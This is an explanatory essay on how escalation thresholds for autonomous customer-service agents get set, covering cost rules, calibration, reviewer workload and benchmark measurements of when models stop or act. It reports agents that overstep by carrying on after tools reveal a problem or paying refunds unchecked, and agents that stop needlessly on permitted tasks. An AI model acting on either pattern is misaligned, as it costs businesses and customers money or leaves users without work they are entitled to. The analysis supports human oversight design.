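# Who sets the escalation thresholds when non-expert customers configure autonomous agents

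## What is an escalation threshold, and who has a hand in setting it?

Companies increasingly use software built on language models for routine work such as answering customers, filing expenses and paying refunds. The software does some of this work on its own and waits for a person to review the rest. An escalation threshold is the rule, or the level of confidence, that determines which work needs review. The employee who writes the rule often works in sales or customer support and has no training in machine learning. People at other companies have already made some of the decisions about the threshold before that employee opens the software.

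### Agents, tool calls and low-code builders

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its loop of planning, acting, checking the result, and adjusting until it completes the task or needs a human. Unlike a conventional automated workflow, which follows a script, an agent chooses its own next step, so somebody has to decide when it should stop and ask.

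The tools are services such as an order database, an email account or a payment system. The model cannot operate them directly. It only produces a structured request, the tool call, and other software runs the operation and returns the result, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. For a refund, the tool call might contain the name of the refund function, an order number and an amount. Ordinary software processes this request before any money moves, and it can check the amount, hold the request or refuse it, regardless of the model's output.

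A low-code builder is software for setting up an agent with forms, menus and plain-language instructions instead of code. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the older kind, automation platforms on which trained end users connect prefabricated blocks on a screen. Many of these platforms now have a separate area for configuring agents. Newer builders require less of the user. In ChatGPT, an employee can type a description of the job, review a draft plan and click a button to build the agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

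The person who does this, the configurer, need not be an engineer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), quotes Ankur Bhatt of the software company Rippling, where a sales consultant built and tested an agent for researching sales prospects "without an engineering team". This is a testimonial, but usage figures also support the point. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a security report, found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with Microsoft's low-code tools in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it had at least one conversation or automatic run in 28 days, so the figure shows how widely the tools have spread but little about how heavily companies use them. Microsoft's summary of the report adds that non-technical employees created many of these agents, though the report gives no share.

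### Four things that go by the name of escalation

Escalation means the agent stops and passes a decision or conversation to a human. People use the word for four arrangements, and "threshold" means something different in each.

In a handoff on request, the agent transfers the whole conversation to a person when the customer asks for one. The threshold is how clearly the customer has to ask. Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, transfers customers who clearly ask for a human, but first offers a transfer to those who type only "agent" or "support".

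An approval gate pauses an agent before a given action until a human allows or refuses it. The agent keeps the conversation and continues after the human decides. The action triggers the pause regardless of how confident the model is, so the threshold is an amount of money or a list of actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions until confidence in the agent grows, and gives "authorizing large refunds" as an example.

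Escalation on low confidence depends on the details of each case. A $20 refund may go to a human because the order record contradicts what the customer says, while a $150 refund with consistent records goes through. The threshold here is a probability, and how well it works depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the permissions that a programmer can give a coding agent for each tool: always allowed, allowed case by case with human approval, or forbidden. A ban differs from case-by-case approval because no human can approve the action, so the customer gets a refusal unless the configurer has also arranged a handoff.

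Real products mix these up. In Microsoft's builder, Copilot Studio, a customer who types "talk to agent" and a customer whose intent the agent cannot work out are both sent to the same built-in topic, named Escalate. Combining them on purpose is also common and sensible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a single rule under which the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success falls below a cut-off, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Different people could set the cut-off, the list and the limit.

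Each of the four can take the form of an enforced rule, which software outside the model applies, or of an instruction, which the model reads and may or may not follow. For an agent that handles refunds, the two forms might look like this:

| Kind | As an enforced rule | As an instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff on request | A "talk to a person" button always transfers the chat | "If the customer wants a person, transfer the chat." |
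| Approval gate | Payment software holds every refund above $100 until a human allows it | "Ask a colleague before you refund more than $100." |
| Low confidence | Software holds any case whose confidence score is below a cut-off | "If you are unsure, ask a colleague." |
| Ban | The agent has no access to the refund tool | "Never issue a refund." |

Thresholds in the right-hand column are easier to write, but those in the left-hand column are more reliable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, describes permissions as rules that this software enforces while the agent runs, so the configurer doesn't have to put them in the prompt. But a rule that seems deterministic can still depend on the model's judgment. Fin offers both forms, and a Fin training lesson presents its data-driven rules as deterministic, with the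 example "issue type is refund". That rule fires only once Fin has classified the conversation as a refund. If a customer writes that the soles have come off and asks what happens now, the model has to decide whether that is a refund request before the rule can apply. A rule that uses the order total from the shop's own records does not have this weakness.

Instructions can also fail in the opposite direction, when a configurer wants fewer escalations. Guidance that tells Fin not to hand over "may not always be followed" when a customer clearly asks for a human, according to Fin's help page. But Declan Ivory, Fin's vice-president of customer support, writes in the company's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it* that rules and guidance can prevent an escalation as easily as trigger one. The help page is more specific and probably the safer guide. A support manager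 who read only Ivory's article would expect more control than the product gives.

### One refund request

Suppose the support manager at a mid-sized online outdoor gear shop uses a low-code builder to set up an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, and grants or refuses refunds. The manager has run the help desk for years and knows the refund policy thoroughly, but has no technical training. The manager writes half a page of instructions, which allow returns within 30 days, make an exception for faulty goods, and end by telling the agent to check with a colleague if anything looks unusual. One evening a customer writes that the sole has split on a pair of $180 boots that arrived 41 days ago.

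The model judges whether a split sole on day 41 is "unusual", and its habits come from the training its provider gives it. Anthropic, for instance, places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. By the company's own measurements, Claude checks in with the user roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. So a model provider can probably train a tendency to stop, though the figure doesn't show whether Claude stops at the right cases. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ substantially in when they escalate and are poorly calibrated. The same last line in the shop's instructions can therefore set a strict threshold with one model and a lax one with another.

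The platform provider supplies the low-code builder and decides which settings it has, what their defaults are, and which fixed minimums customers can tighten but not loosen. It may also be the model provider, as OpenAI is for its workspace agents. In OpenAI's builder, actions that change something in a connected app wait for approval by default, and for some apps the configurer can switch this to "Never ask". Fin refuses to give certain personalised medical, legal and financial advice, and no customer can turn that off. Suppose the shop's builder has OpenAI's default, with one switch for everything the agent does in the order system.

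There is usually an administrator above the configurer, an employee who sets organisation-wide limits on what configurers may do. OpenAI lets administrators on its larger plans control which tools and actions each group of users can use. Zhou and colleagues describe the general pattern as layers of user, project and organisation settings, in which a project cannot override the organisation's constraints. At the shop, the administrator has capped the agent's refunds at $200 because that was already the limit for new help-desk staff.

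The configurer, here the support manager, adjusts the threshold next. In testing, the default gate stopped the agent at every address correction and order note, as well as every refund. The manager set the gate to "Never ask", reasoning that the last line of the instructions would catch unusual cases.

The reviewer, the person who receives an escalation and decides on it, matters only if the agent escalates. Even then, a reviewer with sixty cases waiting may approve nearly everything, so that requiring approval has little effect. There may also be no reviewer. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Escalate topic in agents created in Copilot Studio doesn't transfer the conversation until the configurer adds a step to do so. By default, the customer gets a simple message. Some designs plan for an absent reviewer. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and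 Chen, 2026) describes a template for the low-code platform n8n that sends an approval request to a manager if it times out.

In the shop example, the model reads that faulty goods are an exception to the 30-day rule, detects nothing unusual, and produces a tool call for $180. Because the amount is under the cap, no gate holds the call and the payment goes through.

### A threshold that nobody chose

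The shop's rule is now, in effect, to refund anything up to $200 unless the model flags the case as odd. No one at the shop or its suppliers chose that rule. The administrator picked $200 with human employees in mind, and the manager assumed that day 41 would count as unusual. The platform provider made one setting control both trivial edits and payments, and the model provider trained a general tendency to pause. If the model provider releases a successor that pauses less often and the platform adopts it, the shop's threshold will change without any change to its settings.

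The shop is invented, but some products already report the split it illustrates. Ivory notes in Fin's article that customers can see whether a rise in escalations comes from something they wrote or from Fin's own judgement. Such a report covers only cases that escalated, so the $180 refund would not appear in it.

Leaving out a human approval step also sets a threshold, and in public designs this is by far the most common way to set one. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 publicly shared n8n workflows that use language models. They note that non-experts design the workflows on this type of platform. They traced the connections from each model step to see whether its output could reach an external action, such as sending an email, without human approval. In 1,592 workflows the output went to the action with no check that they could detect, and in another 2,509 it passed only through automatic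 logic such as a conditional branch. Together these are 68% of the total. A human approval step appeared in 167 workflows, or 2.8%.

Those numbers describe public templates, which are often demonstrations, and a company that adopts one may add a gate before using it. An external action can also be as harmless as a Slack message to a colleague. The detection method required explicit signs of approval, such as the phrase "wait for approval", so it may have missed gates that designers labelled differently. On the other hand, a workflow counted toward the 2.8% if just one of its paths had human review, even if the others had none. The study doesn't show how many gates are missing where they matter, but it does show that a configurer who starts from a shared template will usually start without a gate.

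Asking who sets the threshold therefore raises three questions. The first is whose setting, default or training choice determines whether the $180 refund goes out. The second is who knows enough to decide well, including how often the agent errs on such cases and what a wrong refund and a reviewer's time cost. The third is who answers for the result, whether the shop loses money on a wrong refund or the affected person, a customer outside both companies, is wrongly refused one.

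Ivory calls the line between agent and human "a business decision, not just a technical one", and says one named person at the customer's company should own it. This seems right for the rules that person writes. But the shop's manager cannot inspect the model's training and may not know that the $200 cap exists. The outcome could well depend on a platform default, while the model provider has the best figures on the model's errors and the shop bears the loss.

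## How should a threshold be calculated, and who knows the numbers?

The shop arrived at its $200 threshold by accident. To choose one deliberately, it has to compare the time a colleague would spend answering the agent with the expected loss from letting the agent act, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

### The cost rule

Call the cost of one review c, the cost of one error L, and the probability that the agent's decision is right p. If the agent escalates, the shop pays c. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the shop loses (1 − p) × L on average. Assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Escalating is then cheaper when

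c < (1 − p) × L

and rearranging this gives the rule: escalate when

p < 1 − c/L.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs no more than a review, the threshold is zero or lower and the agent should never ask for one.

C. K. Chow published the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an unclear input, and researchers still call it Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general ratio, which subtracts the cost of a correct decision from both c and L. For an agent, that cost is a little computing time, which the shop can ignore.

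DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju applied the rule to agents in *Act or Escalate?* and proved two theorems about it. The first is that for a perfectly calibrated agent, 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. With a higher threshold, the shop pays for some reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent, and with a lower one, it accepts some errors that a review would have prevented more cheaply. Strictly, another threshold does worse only if some cases fall between it and 1 − c/L. If an agent is always either 60% or 99% sure, every threshold in between sorts its cases the same way.

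Suppose a review at the shop takes six minutes and costs $4. If an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 4/40, or 0.90. If an error costs $400, perhaps because the shop wrongly refuses a regular customer who then buys elsewhere, the threshold is 0.99. Counting the full price as the loss, the threshold is about 0.98 for the $180 boots and 0.60 for a $10 pair of laces, but the shop's actual rule treats them alike.

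### What overconfidence costs

The rule requires the true probability that the agent is right, but the agent supplies only an estimate. Suppose an error costs $40, a review costs $4, the threshold is 0.90, and the agent is overconfident by 10 points. On a case where its true chance of being right is 0.82, it reports 0.92 and acts. The expected loss is 0.18 × $40, or $7.20, which is $3.20 more than the cost of a review. The agent's overconfidence lowers the effective threshold to 0.80, although the manager's screen still shows 0.90, so the shop takes an avoidable expected loss, of varying size, on every case with a true probability between 0.80 and 0.90.

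The second theorem in *Act or Escalate?* generalises this by showing that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. An underconfident agent wastes at most the price of a review, here $4 a case, but an overconfident one can lose far more when errors are expensive. If an error costs $400 and the threshold is 0.99, the same 10-point bias lets the agent act on a case where its true probability of being right is 0.89, and the shop loses $44 on average on such a case.

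Once someone has measured a constant bias, the configurer can easily correct it by raising the cut-off by the same amount, but real biases vary from case to case. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that hands difficult tasks to a stronger one, and proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same, the avoidable cost per decision is at most the cost of an error (L) times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability. At the shop, where an error costs $40, an average gap of 10 percentage points gives a ceiling of $4 per decision.

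Shaikh also ran a simulation in which some failures looked exactly like successes. When 30% of failures were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent escalated 37% of cases instead of 47% because the disguised failures raised its confidence. No threshold can fix this, since the disguised failures have the same scores as the successes.

Some errors in the estimates follow a pattern. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of decision. The shop could have one threshold for granting refunds and another for refusing them. This would help if, for example, the agent were overconfident only about refusals. It would also make sense because wrongly granting a refund and wrongly refusing one cost different amounts.

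A useful confidence score has to separate difficult requests from easy ones as well as being right on average. Suppose the agent is right on 98% of the easy requests, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 68% of the rest, so that it is right 92% of the time overall. If it reports 92% confidence on every request, it is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.90 it never escalates. Each difficult request then costs the shop $12.80 on average instead of $4. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Shaikh treats it as an alarm because a large value proves there is a problem, but a small one does not rule it out.

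### When the reviewer can be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is right with probability q, escalating costs c for the review plus (1 − q) × L for the errors that remain. The agent should escalate when

c + (1 − q) × L < (1 − p) × L

which simplifies to p < q − c/L. This is Shaikh's formula for an agent that has finished its work and has only to decide whether to hand it over. (Before that point the formula has another term, for the computing time that the agent saves by stopping early.) The reviewer in that paper is a stronger model, but the algebra is the same for a person.

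With a $4 review and a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, every threshold drops by five points:

| Cost of an error | Threshold, reviewer always right | Threshold, reviewer right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| $40 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| $180 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| $400 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| $4,000 | 0.999 | 0.949 |

The case with a true probability of 0.82 should still go to the reviewer, but the margin is smaller, because escalating it now costs $6 and acting costs $7.20.

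The last column never goes above 0.95, however expensive the error. If an error costs $400 and a well-calibrated agent is 97% sure, acting loses $12 on average. Sending the case to the reviewer loses $24 on average, $4 for the review and $20 for the reviewer's mistakes. The common advice to send high-stakes decisions to a human therefore assumes that the human is better at those particular decisions, which is often true but should be checked.

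q should be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the agent escalates, which are harder than average. Shaikh tested two coding models on 257 programming tasks. The stronger model solved 81% of all tasks, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the weaker one had failed. A human reviewer may do better, because a person can learn things the agent can't, for example by phoning the customer or asking to see the boots.

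### Thresholds that nobody can staff

At 1,000 requests a day with 20% escalated, the shop has 200 cases to review. At six minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours of work a day. A manager who looks only at the 20% may miss this workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an escalation rate is not a policy until someone has worked out how many cases it will send to people.

Suppose two people can each spend six hours a day on reviews, and together they clear 120 cases a day and leave 80 unreviewed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a hard cap on review time, uses Little's law, a standard result from queueing theory, to calculate the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases cleared per day. After one working week, 400 cases are waiting and a new one takes more than three days. After four weeks, the wait is about 13 days. Long before then, somebody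 will probably start approving cases in bulk or switch the gate off, and the configured threshold will no longer determine which cases people actually review.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that when the number of reviews is fixed, the best policy is still a threshold on expected loss, but capacity sets the threshold instead of the cost of a review. The shop would rank each day's cases by expected loss and review the top 120. If the last case reviewed has an expected loss of $6.40, another $4 review would save about $2.40, which is a reason to hire more reviewers.

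The ranking has to use expected loss, not just the agent's confidence. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents that use tools, multiplies the probability that an action is wrong by the consequence if it is. A $20 refund at 70% confidence has an expected loss of $6, and a $180 refund at 95% has one of $9, so the $180 refund should go to the reviewer first even though the agent is more confident about it.

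Six minutes per review may also be too low. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance work, points out that exceptions take longer, so the share of cases a company automates does not determine how much labour it still needs. In its worked scenarios, exceptions take twice the overall average. If six minutes was the shop's average when people handled every request, the escalated cases might take twelve. The 200 reviews would then take 40 hours a day and cost $8 each. The higher cost would also lower the threshold for a $40 error from 0.90 to 0.80, so fewer cases would qualify for review.

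Averages also hide periods of heavy review. In one dataset in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), reviewers had to check 46% of events on average, but the share exceeded a limit of 50% in 41% of the periods observed. A shop that had just sold a faulty batch of boots would have the same problem.

Workload also affects how well people review, so q depends on the threshold. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets worse with each one. Escalating all 125 deliberately difficult actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of the actions let 42% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on real people, so the shop cannot take its threshold from the simulation, but it shows how a stricter threshold could produce a worse result. *Risks and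 Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer and, when cases exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

### Who knows which number

The shop knows most of what the formula needs, including its wages, handling times and rota, and it can estimate q by having a second person recheck some of the reviewed cases. The cost of an error is harder to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company might estimate the costs of a review and an error, using content moderation as an example. It multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate, and estimates the cost of an error from the future business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so under the cost rule the system should escalate only when its confidence is below 36%.

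They also trained a separate predictor of the model's errors and report that it cut expected cost from $132 to $38 for one model, GPT-4o-mini. Both figures look too low. Their formula correctly leaves out the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, but then also subtracts that cost, so it counts the benefit twice. Their figures imply about 54 cents a review, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Counting the benefit once gives roughly $220 for the older method and $120 for the new one, against $127 for no reviews at all. The new predictor is still a large improvement on the older method, but when reviews are this expensive, it costs only slightly less than having no reviewers.

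Calibration is much harder for the shop to find out. The model provider can measure it on test tasks and improve it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to match its confidence to whether the whole task eventually succeeded. In a simulated household, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, though 0.12 is still more than the 0.10 between a 0.90 threshold and certainty. A support manager with a low-code builder cannot retrain the model and may not see the raw scores. Shaikh notes that many hosted models return the probabilities behind their words only after they finish, or not at all.

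The shop also has too few cases to check a high threshold. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a formula for how many consecutive successes are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a success rate is at least a given level. The number is 29 for a rate of 0.90 and 59 for 0.95. The same formula gives 299 for 0.99 and 2,995 for 0.999. If the shop gets two or three disputed high-value refunds a week, checking the 0.99 threshold would take about two to three years, and longer if there is a single error. A platform provider with thousands of shops could collect that many cases in a day or so.

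But the platform provider can't do this entirely alone. Its logs show that the agent paid for the boots, but not whether it should have. The shop finds that out only when the boots reach its returns desk, and the provider needs that result to measure anything. An average across all shops may also be wrong for this shop, because a model's calibration changes with the task.

The shop's manager can calculate that the agent should act only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, but would have to guess which reported confidence corresponds to 90%. The provider can supply that calibration, but would have to guess the shop's costs, and therefore whether the shop wants 90% or 99%.

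The calculation does not require the provider or the manager to guess. Shaikh recommends keeping the estimate of success separate from the decision rule, so that costs enter only at the last step and a change in prices requires no retraining. In a low-code builder, the provider could supply a calibrated probability, the manager could enter what a review and a wrong refund cost, and the software would do the subtraction. The manager would then only have to answer questions about the business, which is what they know. The calculation would still leave out any harm to customers that the shop does not count as its own loss.

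### Where the formula fails

Sometimes nobody knows the costs, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes as the usual situation in practice. A rough guess may be good enough. If the true cost of an error is $80 and the manager enters $40, the threshold is 0.90 instead of 0.95, and only the cases between those two values are routed wrongly. Franc and colleagues also analyse a version that needs no price for a review. The company sets the average loss it will accept on automated decisions and automates as much as it can within that limit, and the best policy is again a threshold. A manager who can't price a review might still be able to say that no more than two automated refunds in a hundred should be wrong.

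Very rare, very large losses are a worse problem. Suppose each request carries a one-in-a-million chance that the agent sends the whole customer database to a stranger, at a cost of $3 million. The expected loss is $3 per request, less than the cost of a review, so under the rule the agent should go ahead. At 1,000 requests a day, a leak would happen about once every three years, and the shop may not survive it. No one at the shop could confirm the one-in-a-million figure either, because that would take about three million requests without a leak. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes replacing the average with a measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. That addresses the problem with averaging, but someone still has to estimate how likely the worst outcomes are.

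It may be better to bar an agent from irreversible actions than to calculate a threshold for them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, only prevention lowers the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, and no amount of monitoring does. The paper assumes that the action takes effect instantly and that monitoring does not change how often it happens, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Those assumptions do fit an alert that reaches the manager after the money has gone. The paper counts a compulsory delay before the action as prevention, and an approval gate should work the same way if the reviewer actually examines the request.

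The formula also applies to one decision at a time, but losses add up across decisions. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. Six agents at their limit would exceed that, and a single price alert could trigger orders from all fifty. At the shop, 200 mistaken refunds of $200 each would cost $40,000, even if each stayed within the cap.

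Errors within a single task add up too. Suppose the agent reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the policy, works out the amount and pays, and is right 97% of the time at each of the five steps. Every step clears a threshold of 0.90, but the whole task succeeds only 85% of the time if the errors never coincide. It succeeds 97% of the time if they always coincide, because one misread order number spoils everything after it. Whether the agent should escalate depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and that can't be worked out from the confidence at each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and tests it on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. Errors at different steps were linked, and the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

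Checking a one-decision threshold at every step can also cause too many escalations, because an agent that carries on may learn something that settles the case. In Shaikh's simulation, a policy that took this into account escalated 40% of cases and got 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for a policy that ignored it. *CASEL* includes options between acting and stopping, such as verifying a detail or asking the user to clarify. For the boots, a photograph of the split sole might settle the case for much less than $4.

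## Does the underlying model have a threshold of its own?

The shop manager's instruction to check anything unusual gives no number, so the agent's threshold depends largely on the model. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models. One usually acted even when its chance of being right was barely above one half. Another escalated most cases even when it was almost certain to be right.

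### How to measure it

The questions came from records of human decisions. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a person would rate higher.

Each trial took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint, and then made a prediction. The hint was a simple statistical rule with its track record, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The instructions mentioned no costs, so the model had no guidance on how sure it had to be.

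A model may escalate because it is unsure, or because it needs a great deal of certainty before it acts. The hint gave the model the odds, so the researchers could isolate how much certainty it needed. They ran 250 cases per condition and fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the implicit threshold.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
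|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%, so the model would escalate most cases even with a perfect hint. The threshold does not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

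Under the cost rule, a 53% threshold suits an error that costs about twice as much as a review, and a 91% threshold suits one that costs about eleven times as much. The shop's reviews cost $4 and its errors cost $40, so it needs a 90% threshold. GPT-5-nano would match that almost exactly, by luck, while GPT-5-mini would act on many cases that a colleague should review.

These figures are rough summaries, because several models sometimes escalated more at a higher accuracy than at a lower one. The subject of the decision also affects how often a model escalates. As a check, the researchers asked six of the models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas, and the hint made little difference. A threshold measured on hotel bookings may therefore not hold for refunds.

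### Overconfidence is a separate problem

The shop's agent gets no hint about its odds, so it relies on its own estimate. To infer that estimate, the researchers removed the hint and found the accuracy level that had produced the same escalation rate. If a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint is right 85% of the time, they infer that it estimates its own accuracy at 85%. This assumes that a model treats its own confidence like a number in the prompt, which may not be true.

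On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ran from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, so a shop that saw only the average would miss that the model underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on Wikipedia comments.

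An overconfident model can still be cautious. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but was also among the quickest to escalate. The shop therefore could not predict how often its agent would stop from a model provider's calibration figures alone.

### What changes the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They set the cost of an error at four times the cost of a review, which makes the right threshold 75%, and counted how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

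| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| One sentence stating the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is not really a failure, because nobody had told the models what an error cost. The second row is more worrying for the shop, because a manager could easily write that sentence, yet it barely helped Qwen. Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen either, because its predictions improved but it escalated less. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight on a test that supplied the odds.

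Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did just as well on the film questions, which the training had left out.

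Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to judge a case, and the shop's agent would still need a trustworthy probability from another source.

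### Agents that have to stop themselves

The experiments used two-way predictions and mostly small or older models, and they prompted the model each time to decide whether to escalate. An agent issuing refunds has to detect the problem and interrupt its own work without that prompt.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record, means it should refuse or ask. The paper separated two abilities using a standard method from signal detection theory. H is the share of should-stop tasks on which a model stops, and F is the share of should-act tasks on which it stops. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve.

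d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two versions apart. A higher c means it leans more towards acting. Of the two measures, c is closer to an implicit threshold, although a higher c corresponds to a lower threshold. The last two columns below follow from d′ and c.

| Model | d′ | c | Stops when it should | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
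| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 | 74% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are about equally good at spotting a problem, but GPT-5.5 is much readier to act. GPT-5.5 is also better at spotting problems than GPT-5, yet it goes ahead in more of the cases where it should stop than GPT-5 does. That is an improvement for a business whose main concern is needless stops, but it may not be for one that fears a few serious errors.

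The cost rule requires more caution when an error would do more harm. Liu and colleagues found little sign that models follow it. Models stopped about equally often whether the task would change something, such as deleting a file or sending money, or only produce a report. In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent carrying on after a tool had already returned the evidence.

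One of their tests resembles what the shop's manager did. They added a sentence telling the agent that it may ask or decline if it can't complete the request correctly or an important detail is unclear. Gemini 3 Flash then handled 65.5% of the should-stop tasks correctly, up from 44.0%, and lost only about five points on the tasks where it should act. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, gained about nine points on the should-stop tasks but lost ten on the others, and it got both versions of a pair right less often. Wording that a manager finds by trial and error with one model may therefore not work as well with another.

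Models also differ in how often they ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on incomplete office tasks, with a simulated colleague they could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The questions came late, on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. In a separate experiment, telling agents the missing goal 10% of the way through raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, but telling them halfway through raised it only to 0.44.

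More questions are not always better, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models often intervene when an acceptable action is already available. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with simulated users who left things out of their requests. On information-gathering tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while the other seven asked in 5% or fewer. Only 24% of all the agents' questions concerned something the user had omitted. Clear instructions helped. On tasks that required action, agents asked first in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the result and in 16% where the user told them to go ahead.

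The newest models are much better at asking for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests models on programming and database tasks with essential details hidden. In April 2026, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to work out what to ask. On Scale Labs' December *HiL-Bench* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and GPT-6 Astra 65, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the April paper. The higher scores probably reflect greater skill at the tasks as well as better questions. Not every release improves on the last. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32, below the older GPT-5.5 at 40, though the margins of error overlap.

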